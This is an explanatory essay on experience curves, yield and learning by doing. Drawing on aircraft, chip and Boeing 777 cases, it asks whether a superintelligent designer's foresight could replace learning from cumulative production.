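# Learning by doing and experience curves: can foresight replace cumulative production?

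## Experience curves, yield and the question of foresight

An experience curve shows how the unit cost of a product changes with the total number of units its makers have produced so far (cumulative production). For most manufactured goods, unit cost falls as cumulative production grows, and for many, each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by about the same percentage. Defect rates often fall in the same way. Economists and engineers have studied the pattern since the 1930s, and companies have based business strategies on it.

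Researchers still disagree about why experience curves occur. Making a product may teach people things they could not have learned any other way. If so, even a brilliant designer would need experience from production. Or human engineers may have been able to work out the lessons beforehand but mostly failed to, so a good enough designer could achieve much of the improvement with less cumulative production.

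### Wright's airframes

Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He plotted cost and its components against each airplane's place in the production sequence, and on logarithmic scales the line looked straight. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, notes that after years of collecting data Wright had only a small sample, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other. Potter's *Where are my damn learning curves?*, an essay on why construction seems to lack such curves, gives Wright's main result as a 20% fall in labour hours with each doubling of cumulative output.

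A straight line on logarithmic scales is a power law:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the x-th, and b is the steepness of the decline. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−b). The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). The claim that experience curves have this shape is called Wright's law.

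At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.32. After ten doublings, from unit 1 to unit 1,024, the unit cost falls to 0.8^10, or about 11% of where it started. But each doubling takes twice as many additional units as the one before, for the same 20% reduction. The fifth takes 16, the tenth takes 512, and the twentieth takes over half a million. So a product gets cheaper quickly when it is new and more slowly as it ages, even if b never changes.

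The older literature names a curve by the cost that remains after a doubling, so a 20% learning rate is an "80 per cent curve". Because b is close to one third, RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* also calls it the "minus one-third curve". According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's own hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the airplanes so far, not the cost of the latest one. If the average falls as x^(−b), total cost grows as x^(1−b), and the next unit costs about (1 − b) times the average, or 68% of it in the example. After the first few units, both costs fall by the same 20% per doubling, so the distinction has little effect on the learning rate.

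The pattern also appeared on a much larger scale in wartime production. Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle built almost all of the company's 6,981 B-17 heavy bombers. The five delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. Mishina fits the usual curve to these figures and gets a learning rate of 27.9%, though he argues that this simple fit is biased.

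### How much the rates differ

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer. They fitted the formula to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecast with what followed. Wright's law gave the best forecasts of the formulas they compared, but a plain exponential decline in cost over time did nearly as well, which is one reason to doubt that production itself causes costs to fall.

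The steepness of experience curves varies greatly between products. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives exponents for 51 products, most of them from the database that Nagy and his collaborators built. The table shows a few of these exponents as learning rates, and the average growth of cumulative production as a doubling time.

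| Product | b | Learning rate | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.206 | 13% | 7.5 |
| Beer | 0.235 | 15% | 4.7 |
| Solar panels | 0.380 | 23% | 2.2 |
| Ethylene | 0.526 | 31% | 6.1 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.680 | 38% | 1.1 |
| Transistors | 0.849 | 44% | 1.2 |

Potter puts most production between 10% and 40% per doubling, and the median of the 51 products is about 34%. The highest figures are somewhat suspect. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much each industry had made before its data began, and for slow-growing products that correction raises the exponent. Milk comes out at an implausible 83%. Its series also measures performance instead of cost, and at the growth rate in the data, its cumulative production would take about a century to double. Many of the other series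 are prices, which change with profit margins as well as costs. Even for solar panels, one of the best-studied cases, the number depends on the series. Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* gives about 20%, while the table has 23%.

The doubling time in the last column matters as much as the learning rate. Aluminium has more than twice the learning rate of wind turbines, but its cumulative production took over seven years to double, compared with two for turbines. Transistors had both a high learning rate and a short doubling time, so their cost fell by nearly half about every fourteen months.

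### What the curve lumps together

An experience curve plots cost only against cumulative units produced, so its slope combines several different causes. Learning by doing is improvement that results from producing, as when a riveter gets faster or an engineer redraws a bracket after hearing from the shop floor that it is awkward to fit. Economies of scale depend on output per day rather than on how many units have already been made, so a new factory of the same size would have them from its first day. Potter's examples are a larger, more efficient boiler and a second shift that spreads the fixed costs over more output. Research could in principle lower the cost of a product while the factory stood idle. Cheaper aluminium lowers the cost of every airframe, including the first one off a new line.

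Wright himself confused learning with scale, or at least saw no need to separate them. The causes he listed, which Mishina quotes, include the workman's growing proficiency, fewer changes "to disconcert the workman", set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that lets less skilled people do the job. Mishina notes that this is almost exactly Adam Smith's explanation of the pin factory. Smith was explaining an effect of scale, in which ten workers who divided up the operations could make 48,000 pins a day.

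Data alone seldom show how much cumulative production and the current rate of output each contribute to efficiency, because in most industries the two rise together. The B-17 is a rare exception. By December 1944, production had fallen from a peak of 362 airplanes a month to 100, and hours per airframe had risen back to 21,357. The plant had more experience than ever, so something besides accumulated experience had been holding the hours down.

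The slope also depends on what counts as the product. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) stresses, Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later writers have applied his formula to whole industries, where new designs replace old ones, and the resulting learning rates can be several times larger. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) uses data on 4,405 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025. Across the industry, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell by 21.2% with each doubling of cumulative payload. Within a single family of rockets, it fell by roughly 6% with each doubling of that family's own cumulative payload, after adjusting for changes common to all rockets in a given year. The industry figure is therefore a poor measure of how fast a rocket factory learns. Up to 1995, the industry's entire decline came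 from payload moving to cheaper rockets, while costs within families rose.

The dispute over foresight is about the narrow sort of learning, and whether a better designer could know, before the factory has run, what they would have learned from running it. Nobody doubts that such a designer could produce a better design.

### Yield and defect density

In some industries, learning by doing is mainly a matter of raising yield, the share of units started that come out working. Yield matters greatly to semiconductor makers because they process many chips together on one silicon wafer and pay for the whole wafer however many of the chips work. A particle or a broken line in the wrong place ruins a chip. Defect density is the average number of these fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer.

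A simple formula connects the two. Suppose flaws land independently and evenly at random. The number on a chip of area A then follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of rare independent events) with an average of A × D, where D is the defect density. A chip works only if that number is zero, and the probability of zero is

yield = e^(−A·D)

For a chip of 1 square centimetre, a density of 0.5 flaws per square centimetre gives a yield of 61%, and cutting the density to 0.1 raises the yield to 90%. The wafer costs the same, so each working chip is about a third cheaper. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, around the size of the largest ordinary processors, the same improvement raises the yield from under 2% to 45%. The cost of a working chip then falls nearly twenty-five-fold, which decides whether a chip of that size is commercially viable.

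(Real flaws cluster. At a given average density, clustering leaves more chips untouched than the formula implies, and engineers have refinements for this. A mistake in the design that spoils the same spot on every chip isn't random at all.)

Small losses compound in a similar way over a long process. If a process has 1,000 steps and each independently ruins one unit in a thousand, only 37% of units survive to the end. If each step ruins one in ten thousand, 90% survive. A production line can therefore lose most of its units even when every step looks nearly perfect by itself. This is a large part of the difficulty of the production ramp, the period in which a new process goes from first output to full volume and normal yield.

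Yield can't explain a whole experience curve, because it can't exceed 100%. A chip maker already at 90% can cut costs by only another tenth by eliminating every remaining flaw. The 44% drop in transistor cost with each doubling of cumulative production, over nearly four decades of data, must therefore have come mostly from other sources, above all from making transistors smaller. But each new generation of smaller transistors brings a new process, and yield has to be raised again for that process.

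### The question

How many units must a designer of a given ability produce, and in how many successive rounds, before a new product reaches a given cost or yield?

Wright's formula counts only the units produced, not the feedback cycles completed. In each cycle, a factory changes the process, makes units, measures them and decides on the next change. A factory can make a thousand units in one batch and study them all at once, or make ten batches of a hundred and change the process after each. The ten batches take ten cycles, or two and a half years if each cycle lasts three months, and making the batches bigger doesn't shorten that time. More factories can make more units at once, but an experiment whose design depends on the previous result can't start until that result is in.

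Foresight here means predicting defects and their fixes from theory, existing data and simulation, without making the product at scale. The existing data includes what others have already learned in their factories. Whether foresight is enough also depends on the target yield. A designer might foresee enough to reach a yield of 60% on the first attempt and still need many more attempts to reach 95%.

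Potter retells a case from 1964 that shows how hard it can be to say what foresight would have caught. A company forged wrenches in a die, which wore larger with use until the wrenches were out of tolerance. A new man on the evening shift began tinkering with the furnace temperature, and the wrenches' dimensions became erratic. The investigator who traced the problem to him also noticed that the steel could be forged much hotter than the specification allowed, and that hotter forgings shrank more as they cooled. So the company made its dies smaller, started each one at the lowest workable temperature, and turned up the heat as the die wore. Each die then lasted three times as long. Any engineer knows that metal shrinks on cooling, and the company could have found out how much heat the steel could take with a furnace and a few bars, without a production run. But no one thought to ask until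 after an accident in production, and it is not obvious how much cleverer the original designer would have had to be to do so.

Wright's own views seem to support both sides of the question. Aircraft Engineering's *Production and the Industry* (1938), an editorial on a lecture he gave in London, reports that he advised designers to concentrate on aerodynamic and structural refinement and leave much of how to make the parts to the ingenuity of the shop. This advice implies that he expected people in the factory to work out methods during production. In the same lecture he reported that engineers from the car industry had shown aircraft makers a "tremendous number" of useful methods they hadn't known about. The aircraft makers thus learned, without building any more airplanes, methods that car makers had learned over their own long production runs.

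Whether foresight can replace cumulative production matters to the dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at intellectual work. A lead in thinking becomes a lead in chips, robots or weapons only as fast as someone can get factories to work. Suppose (the numbers are invented and leave out construction) that a new plant takes two years to design and then six three-month rounds to reach normal yield. An AI that finishes the design in an afternoon cuts the total from three and a half years to one and a half. After that, only fewer or shorter rounds can save more time. The question matters more if automated factories build more and better automated factories, an accelerating process that the researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an industrial explosion, because each new kind of factory has to get through its own ramp-up before it can build the next.

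## The case that factories learn only by producing

Some economists and engineers believe that a factory's most valuable lessons come only from running it. On this view, a better designer starts with a better first version but still has to make units to find out what is wrong with them. Writers who doubt that superintelligence would transform the world quickly use the same belief to predict that an AI, however clever, will be slowed by the need to learn from production.

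### Problems that turn up in use

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave learning by doing its name in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Growth economists had found that the accumulation of machines could not by itself explain two centuries of rising output. They attributed the rest to technological progress, which their models assumed would happen as time passed. Arrow called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to act on. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Arrow reviewed theories of learning from several disciplines and concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones.

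Wright's airframes also impressed Arrow, but they fit this conclusion awkwardly, because building the same airplane again looks a lot like repetition. In response, he measured experience by cumulative investment, the total of all the machines firms had ever installed, instead of by cumulative output. Each new machine changes the work and brings new problems, so people keep learning.

One of Arrow's own examples, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, doesn't fit even then. It went fifteen years without new investment, yet its output per man-hour rose by about 2% a year, or 35% in total. Arrow attributed the gain to experience because he saw no other explanation. That leaves open what the ironworkers learned and whether a good engineer could have told them most of it on the first day.

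Arrow's principle that learning requires problems is also too weak to show that nothing can replace the factory. A laboratory or a small pilot line can supply problems too, so one would have to show that some problems come up only in the factory.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Learning by using* (1983) that economists had overlooked a category of learning that happens after a product leaves the factory, and that it probably mattered more as technology became more complex. The customers, rather than the producer, learn to get more out of a good by changing how they operate it (Nemet 2008, quoted in *Learning-by-using*). Nemet looked for this in California's wind turbines by tracking how much of their potential output they delivered over the years.

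Rosenberg's best-known example is the jet engine. Citing his work, *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) reports that after an engine has been in service for a decade, its maintenance may cost only 30% of what it cost at first. Better knowledge of how long parts last could explain the drop. An airline that doesn't yet know how long a turbine blade lasts has to inspect it often and replace it early. Once it has years of service records, it can safely wait longer, even if nobody has altered the engine.

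Better design tools have not ended such surprises. The Air Current reports that airlines flying the newest single-aisle jets have had to send engines away for very expensive overhauls after disappointingly few flights. GE Aerospace has responded with "durability kits" for its Leap engines, which should extend the time before the first overhaul to roughly what the company originally promised. Its engineers had decades more data and far more computing power than the ones Rosenberg studied, but they still overestimated the engines' durability.

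The extracts from Rosenberg's book in cpsreadingroom's *inside black box rosenberg* (2024) include other cases. Metal fatigue in aircraft showed up only after long use. The economist Burton Klein thought that radar developers had probably spent much more on reliability than on all their other problems combined. He also thought that the faults in new equipment, and the time needed to fix them, were among the hardest things to predict about it. When Bell Laboratories introduced electronic telephone exchanges, the programs malfunctioned in situations the designers hadn't thought of. Prescott Mabon claims in his history of the laboratories that only real traffic could have revealed all the faults.

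The telephone exchange is an unusual case because Bell's own people had written the programs, so nothing about the machine was hidden from them. They didn't know everything that callers would do. But the telephone company had been carrying calls for decades and could, in principle, have recorded a great deal of traffic and played it back to a trial exchange. Mabon's claim that no development laboratory could have done the job therefore seems too strong.

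Rosenberg also quotes William Hughes, who studied the push towards larger power stations. Hughes thought the greatest uncertainties lay in problems that might not show up until a generating unit had been running for a few years. He wrote that the experience needed "cannot be acquired by increasing the number of similar new units". He therefore thought the industry as a whole should usually build between two and half a dozen of the new units in the first two or three years of a major advance.

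This is a serious problem for the view that designers can foresee everything, and it is nearly as serious for Wright's law. If a boiler tube takes three years to crack, a utility that builds a hundred boilers at once finds out no sooner than one that builds five, and then has a hundred boilers to repair. The utility learns from time in operation, and cumulative production is only a rough proxy for that. Engineers can sometimes compress operating time. A test rig can flex a wing day and night, putting it through years of flights in months. But for slow corrosion, or for several kinds of wear acting together, speeding up the test may change the result.

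### What the workforce knows

Some of what a factory learns is never written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, observing that we can know more than we can tell. His stock example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it does not teach someone to ride.

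Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology and industry, applies the idea to manufacturing and calls it process knowledge. A company may own the machines and the written instructions and still be unable to make the product well, because much of the necessary skill belongs to the engineers and line workers who run the process every day, and to their suppliers. If production stops and these people scatter, the company loses that skill. Baetjer (2000), in *Capital as Embodied Knowledge*, similarly argues that the knowledge that goes into a new machine starts out dispersed among many people, often in tacit form, and that they have to interact to combine it, which takes time.

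If Wang is right, a factory's plans describe it incompletely, and an AI that had read every manual and patent would still be missing much of what makes the factory work. Wright assumed something similar when he advised leaving production methods to the ingenuity of the shop. Hours per airframe at Boeing's Seattle plant rose in late 1944 as output fell, but this is poor evidence of the loss of skill that Wang describes, because the plant also had fewer airplanes over which to spread its fixed labour.

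But even when workers can't explain what they know, a designer may be able to learn it another way. An engineer who has never ridden a bicycle can derive the bicycle rule from ordinary mechanics and build a machine that balances by it. Likewise, an operator may know by the sound of a press that it needs adjusting but be unable to say how they can tell, while a computer could be trained to detect the same thing from sound recordings and a record of which parts failed. Someone still has to run the press to make the recordings, but the skill needn't take as long to acquire the second time or depend on particular people staying in their jobs.

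### Kelly, Reed and the missing data

The technology writer Kevin Kelly applied the argument to superintelligence. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he imagines an AI smarter than any human appearing one day in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He is replying to a story in which such an AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories that synthesise proteins, and two days later has the ingredients for a device that builds more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly thinks the story confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it hard enough.

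Kelly's examples come from science. He argues that no one can learn how a cell ages by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Without a collider, he says, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would discover nothing new about subatomic particles. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind doesn't make a cell divide faster. A simulated cell may run quickly, but checking the simulation against real cells takes as long as real cells take. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would think of. Kelly (2017) later listed five assumptions for which he saw no evidence, including the idea that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

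Part of the story Kelly mocked has since come true. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences, which used to take a laboratory months or years for a single protein. DeepMind trained it on well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. Kelly was right that the knowledge had to start with experiments, but wrong if he meant that each new answer would need its own experiment. The second point matters more for a factory, because a designer who can generalise from other people's production runs may need far fewer new ones.

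Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a newer version of this argument about the skills of AI systems rather than factories. He expects AI companies to automate their own research without quickly getting an AI that is good at everything else, because getting good at most things takes practice and the material to practise on is missing. Reed thinks that for most tasks, the text AI systems learn from contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better algorithms might learn more from each example, but even an enormous improvement wouldn't help where there are no examples.

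Reed doesn't think simulation can replace real production. An AI confined to a data centre has no reliable way to tell whether it is getting better at a real task or only at its own test of the task. (The essay takes its title from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) He also argues, more speculatively, that customers' preferences show up only when they choose what to buy, so some of the data doesn't exist until a product reaches the market.

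The argument about customers mostly doesn't carry over to manufacturing. A chip defect doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the chemistry that causes it was the same before the factory opened, so a small experiment could in principle expose it. The chess comparison carries over better, but factories keep logs and measurements of what they did, which are much closer to records of games than to commentary. But manufacturers own these records, and Reed himself concludes that the owners of such data have more power than they realise.

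He also considers an AI that knows little about the world when it is deployed but then learns very fast. He doubts that anyone could develop one without testing it on varied real problems. He may be right, but this is the possibility that matters most for factories. An AI that needs fifty wafers to learn what human engineers learn from five thousand would still have to learn by producing, but it would avoid most of the cost.

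### Chips and the limits of simulation

The position is most convincing in semiconductor manufacturing. A wafer passes through hundreds or thousands of steps, and a slight change to one can cause a defect that appears only hundreds of steps later. Some defects have several causes at once, such as a contaminated chemical and a machine that has drifted out of adjustment. Others are so rare that they show up only at high volume, and some leave no trace in the factory's sensor data. A wafer also takes months to process, so an AI that could read the results and choose the next change instantly would still have to wait for the wafers to be finished. An AI that did all the chip industry's desk work many times faster than people might therefore increase chip output only modestly for some years, especially since new plants and lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns) also take years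 to build.

An AI could avoid the wait if it could calculate the wafer results in advance. The pseudonymous writer titotal argues that no computer can simulate materials exactly, however intelligent the program running on it. An exact description of interacting quantum particles generally needs a number for every combination of states that they could be in together. If each particle has only two possible states, n particles have 2^n combinations. For 300 particles, this is about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cube of silicon 10 nanometres on a side contains about 50,000 atoms and 700,000 electrons.

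Physicists therefore approximate. Their most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point in space, which is far easier to compute. But the method relies on a formula that nobody knows exactly, and the common approximations to it can be very inaccurate. The simplest ones put silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, at about half its real value.

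titotal's limit means that a superintelligence couldn't compute a factory from first principles, but engineers have never worked that way. They don't calculate a bridge's strength from the electrons in its steel. They measure the steel once and use the number in every later bridge, and chip engineers use a measured band gap in the same way. So the limit rules out one extreme form of foresight, the kind that uses no measurements. It leaves open how far a designer could get with good approximations and a few well-chosen measurements, and the simulation needed for a particular decision may be much cruder than an exact one.

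### Three claims to test

Most of these arguments rest on at least one of three claims about factories, and evidence could disprove any of them.

One argument that factories learn only by producing is that the relevant facts aren't available beforehand. One way to test this is to ask, for each fault that turned up in a new process, whether anybody already had the information needed to prevent it. Von Hippel and Tyre did this for two machines used to assemble circuit boards. An objection is that people often have the information but fail to see that it matters, and a better designer might see it. Where the fact is missing, a cheap experiment may be enough to supply it.

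Another argument is that there are too many interactions to compute. Rosenberg held that products and their surroundings sometimes interact in ways too complex to predict, and von Hippel and Tyre agree. A process with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs of steps and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations have no significant effect, though, and a designer who understands the physics can ignore them or leave margins wide enough that they don't matter. The argument would fail if designers could regularly predict the yield of a new process from simulation and small trials.

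The last argument is that each correction reveals the next fault. A wafer ruined at step 40 gives no information about step 400, and fixing one fault may cause another. If faults hide one another in this way, a factory needs some minimum number of rounds of production and correction, which neither intelligence nor larger batches can reduce. But a designer who expects several faults can correct them all in the same round, and can test step 400 on wafers from an older line that already works.

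## The case that foresight can replace most production

Those who think foresight can replace most production accept that factories learned mainly by producing, and that many faults first appeared on the line or in service. But they deny that the lessons required so much production. They think an experience curve measures how slowly particular people learned from their factories, given the theory and instruments they had. Wright's formula has no term for the learner's ability, and every curve plotted so far uses data from human organisations. The curves show how many units were enough for those organisations to learn, but a better learner might have needed far fewer.

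### What an ideal reasoner could get from the evidence

The most extreme version of this argument is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, transmitting one bit at a time. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture-like grid. The next grid arrives ten years later. By then physicists have two leading theories of what the first one depicts, and the second grid favours one of them. After the third, they have to make a major correction, but from the fifth onwards the grids look almost exactly as people expect. The senders are slow, rather dim aliens. Humanity works out their physics, reads a few of their scientific papers and builds nanotechnology in their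 world, within three of the aliens' days.

In Yudkowsky's analogy, the aliens in the story represent us, and humanity represents a superintelligence. He concludes that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He also claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam feed of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with.

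The halving limit is very generous. Suppose one of a chip process's 1,000 steps is ruining the chips, and each step is equally suspect. Ten yes-or-no results are enough to identify it if each eliminates half of the remaining suspects, because 2^10 = 1,024. If three steps do damage only in combination, there are about 166 million groups of three to consider, but the theoretical minimum is still only 28 results. The number of possible interactions is therefore a weaker argument for mass production than it looks. (Real wafers fail for several reasons at once, so each reliable result may take many wafers. And the calculation is useless if the true cause isn't among the suspects.)

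titotal, the writer who argued that no computer can simulate materials exactly, attacked the apple example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* (2023). Newton's theory implies that two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. More frames of the same fall would add little. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass in his own illustrations came from animation software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that confidently inferred either theory from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

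titotal seems right about the apple, although he reads Yudkowsky as claiming more than that the theory would be one hypothesis among others. The weaker claim is still valuable in a factory. An engineer with the true cause on a list of twenty suspects can test all twenty, while one who has never thought of it may run the line for a year. But someone still has to do the tests, with instruments that can detect the effect. titotal himself grants that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experiments. That concession is nearly enough for the case for foresight, which needs only that a better designer could learn from far fewer units.

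### Right at the first attempt

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested some possible examples that are more practical in an online discussion with Davidson about the industrial explosion. Modern engineers could build a rope bridge that carries a hundred men at the first attempt, while an ancient culture might have built, by his guess, about a thousand bridges that broke or used too much rope before getting it right. Food chemists who find a toxin in a new product can add a cooking step to remove it, while traditional cultures might have taken thousands of years to stumble on a similar step.

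The bridge is easy to check. If a rope spans a gap of length L, sags by s in the middle and carries a total load W spread evenly along it, it pulls horizontally on each anchor with a force

H = W·L / (8·s)

A hundred men of 75 kilograms each weigh about 74 kilonewtons. On a 30-metre bridge that sags by 3 metres, the horizontal tension H is 92 kilonewtons. Each anchor also holds up half the load, which brings the tension at the ends to about 99 kilonewtons, the weight of ten tonnes. If a sample of the rope breaks at a load of three tonnes, four ropes would just hold the men (ignoring the weight of the bridge). Seventeen ropes would give a fivefold margin for rot, wind and people jumping about. The builder can work this out by testing one piece of rope, without building trial bridges.

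Bitter cassava root releases cyanide, which people in the Amazon remove by a long routine of grating, rinsing and waiting. The damage from poorly prepared cassava can take years to appear, so a cook learns little from trial and error, but a chemist can measure the cyanide in an afternoon.

Davidson replied that people had needed a lot of trial and error to learn the scientific method in the first place. That is true, but the bridge builder doesn't have to repeat that trial and error, and neither would an AI that starts with everything in the engineering literature. Kokotajlo and Davidson also debated whether the AI's advantage would be a single jump or a permanently steeper curve, but the point holds in either case.

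### Learning from fewer examples

Existing AI systems are nothing like Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson estimates that today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a person processes in a lifetime. But he expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own software at an accelerating rate inside a data centre. He thinks one result would be a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a human does, and possibly fewer.

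Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on software and mathematics could also work in a factory, because training algorithms transfer well to new tasks even though the networks they train transfer badly. The AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory.

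Davidson expects data shortages to slow the process. AIs will have no human writing to learn from about the techniques they invent, and once they surpass human experts they can no longer improve by copying those experts. But he argues that such obstacles lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. If two successive stages would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and one and a half, and progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if the whole explosion took more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before it, and thinks missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

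Even an AI that learns efficiently would need data from real jobs. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, an AI would have about 300 years of experience after four months. Companies may refuse to share these recordings, but he guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

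Davidson partly answers Reed, who doubted that anyone could develop a fast learner without testing it on varied real problems. Davidson would develop the learner on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and on a few real ones, and keep what transfers. The plan seems sensible, though no one has yet shown that it works for running a factory.

Better algorithms can't make up for what the recordings leave out. The recordings would contain much of what today's operators know, perhaps including skills they can't put into words. But 300 years of experience gathered in four months covers only what happened in those months, and only in processes that already exist. It wouldn't show that a new boiler design cracks after three years.

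### The Boeing 777

Boeing's 777 airliner is a good test of how far analysis can replace physical trials. On earlier airliners, parts that didn't fit together in the factory had been a major reason for redesign. For the 777, which Boeing launched in 1990, engineers modelled the parts in three dimensions and assembled the airplane on a computer before releasing the designs. This "digital preassembly" replaced the usual physical mock-up.

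Glende (1997), the programme's chief engineer for systems, reports the results in *The Boeing 777*. Changes and fitting problems were 60% to 90% lower than on the earlier 767. On a typical 777, four or five of about 1,700 hydraulic lines needed rework because they didn't fit, compared with hundreds on an airplane designed without digital models. Producing the digital data took about 60% more engineering effort than producing equivalent drawings, but Boeing still projected a saving of 15% to 20% in the cost of the programme. At a learning rate of 20%, one doubling of cumulative production saves roughly as much, so the new methods let Boeing reach a given cost after building perhaps half as many airplanes. This estimate is generous to digital preassembly, because the projection was Boeing's own and the company had also put designers and manufacturing staff in the same teams.

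Boeing supplemented its computer work with physical tests. It loaded one airframe until the wing broke and put another through simulated flights around the clock. Five test airplanes flew, and the version with Pratt & Whitney engines made almost 1,600 flights. The engineers also studied the service records of earlier models to find what had caused old problems, so some of their foresight came from airplanes that others had already built.

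The 777 still had many problems in service. United Airlines began carrying passengers on it in June 1995, and the following February a United executive wrote to Boeing calling the plane's reliability "a major disappointment". *United Unhappy With 777* (The Seattle Times, 1996) reports that mechanical problems had disrupted departures twice as often as United expected. Norris and Kingsley-Jones, reviewing the first year of service for Flight International, report that United's original list had around 100 open items. Springs broke in the cargo hold and cracked in the landing gear. Water reached a cable seal by an undetected path and froze a door mechanism, which the crew thawed with hair dryers. After turbulence, the tail sometimes swung from side to side, making people at the back airsick. Norris reported that Boeing sent a team on passenger flights to confirm this problem and planned test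 flights to identify the exact motion.

Still, the 777 was much more reliable early on than its predecessors. In its first three months with United, its schedule reliability (roughly, the share of departures without mechanical disruption) was 97.7%. The 767 had started below 90% and took eighteen months to reach the same level.

United did not need many airplanes to find the faults, since it had only about a dozen at the end of the first year. The trials that simulated airline service had carried no cargo or cabin crew, and nobody had opened the door that later froze. More realistic trials with the same few airplanes would probably have caught several of the problems. The faults are therefore much better evidence that designers need to test their designs than that they need to produce them in large numbers.

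The factory's own learning is harder to interpret. According to FlightGlobal, the first 777-300ER, the 423rd airplane on the line, took 40% fewer hours to build than the first 777-300, which was the 94th. Cumulative production doubled slightly more than twice between them, so hours fell by about 21% per doubling, close to Wright's 20%. This figure is rough because it comes from two airplanes of different versions. Digital design may have reduced the hours needed at the start, but there was evidently still more to learn from production.

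But some of those lessons weren't new. The manager who led the preparations for the 300ER had learned his trade at Ford and Toyota. Flight International reported that Boeing also put the 777 on a moving assembly line, using methods from the car industry, to save a further 10% to 20% of the hours. Car makers had used moving lines since before the First World War. Wright had made the same point about car engineers decades earlier, in his London lecture. These examples support the view that experience curves partly measure how slowly companies pick up what others already know.

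Other lessons do seem to have come from production. Boeing later used robots on the 777's forward and aft fuselage, then replaced them with a simpler system called flex tracks. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* attributes the change to experience, which showed that flex tracks gave better quality and needed less handwork. Boeing also assembled its next new airliner, the 787, virtually before building it. According to FlightGlobal, the company said the first virtual assembly had worked perfectly, with all the parts fitting. But new technologies and manufacturing techniques then brought long delays and a steeper learning curve than usual, according to AirInsight. The virtual assembly hadn't established that the factories could make and assemble the parts smoothly.

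### From bridges to yield

A rope bridge is a much easier case for foresight than a chip factory, because its builder knows the relevant physical law, can measure every quantity in the formula, and can use four times as much rope as necessary.

Wide safety margins transfer least well to other technologies. Aircraft designers typically allow for one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, because extra strength adds weight. That leaves much less room for error than a fivefold margin, so a test to destruction is worth the expense. A chip process with 1,000 steps leaves even less room, because small losses at each step compound. Chip designers can add some margin. Memory chips, for example, include spare rows of cells to replace faulty ones, but the spares take up silicon and don't help against a fault that damages every row.

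Engineers can only partly predict how a new process will behave from known scientific laws. They understand most of the physics of a chip process, but can't always calculate what it implies for a particular machine and chemical. How much can be predicted also varies in drug making, where the economist Gary Pisano found that laboratory work could replace much more factory experience in chemical synthesis than in biotechnology.

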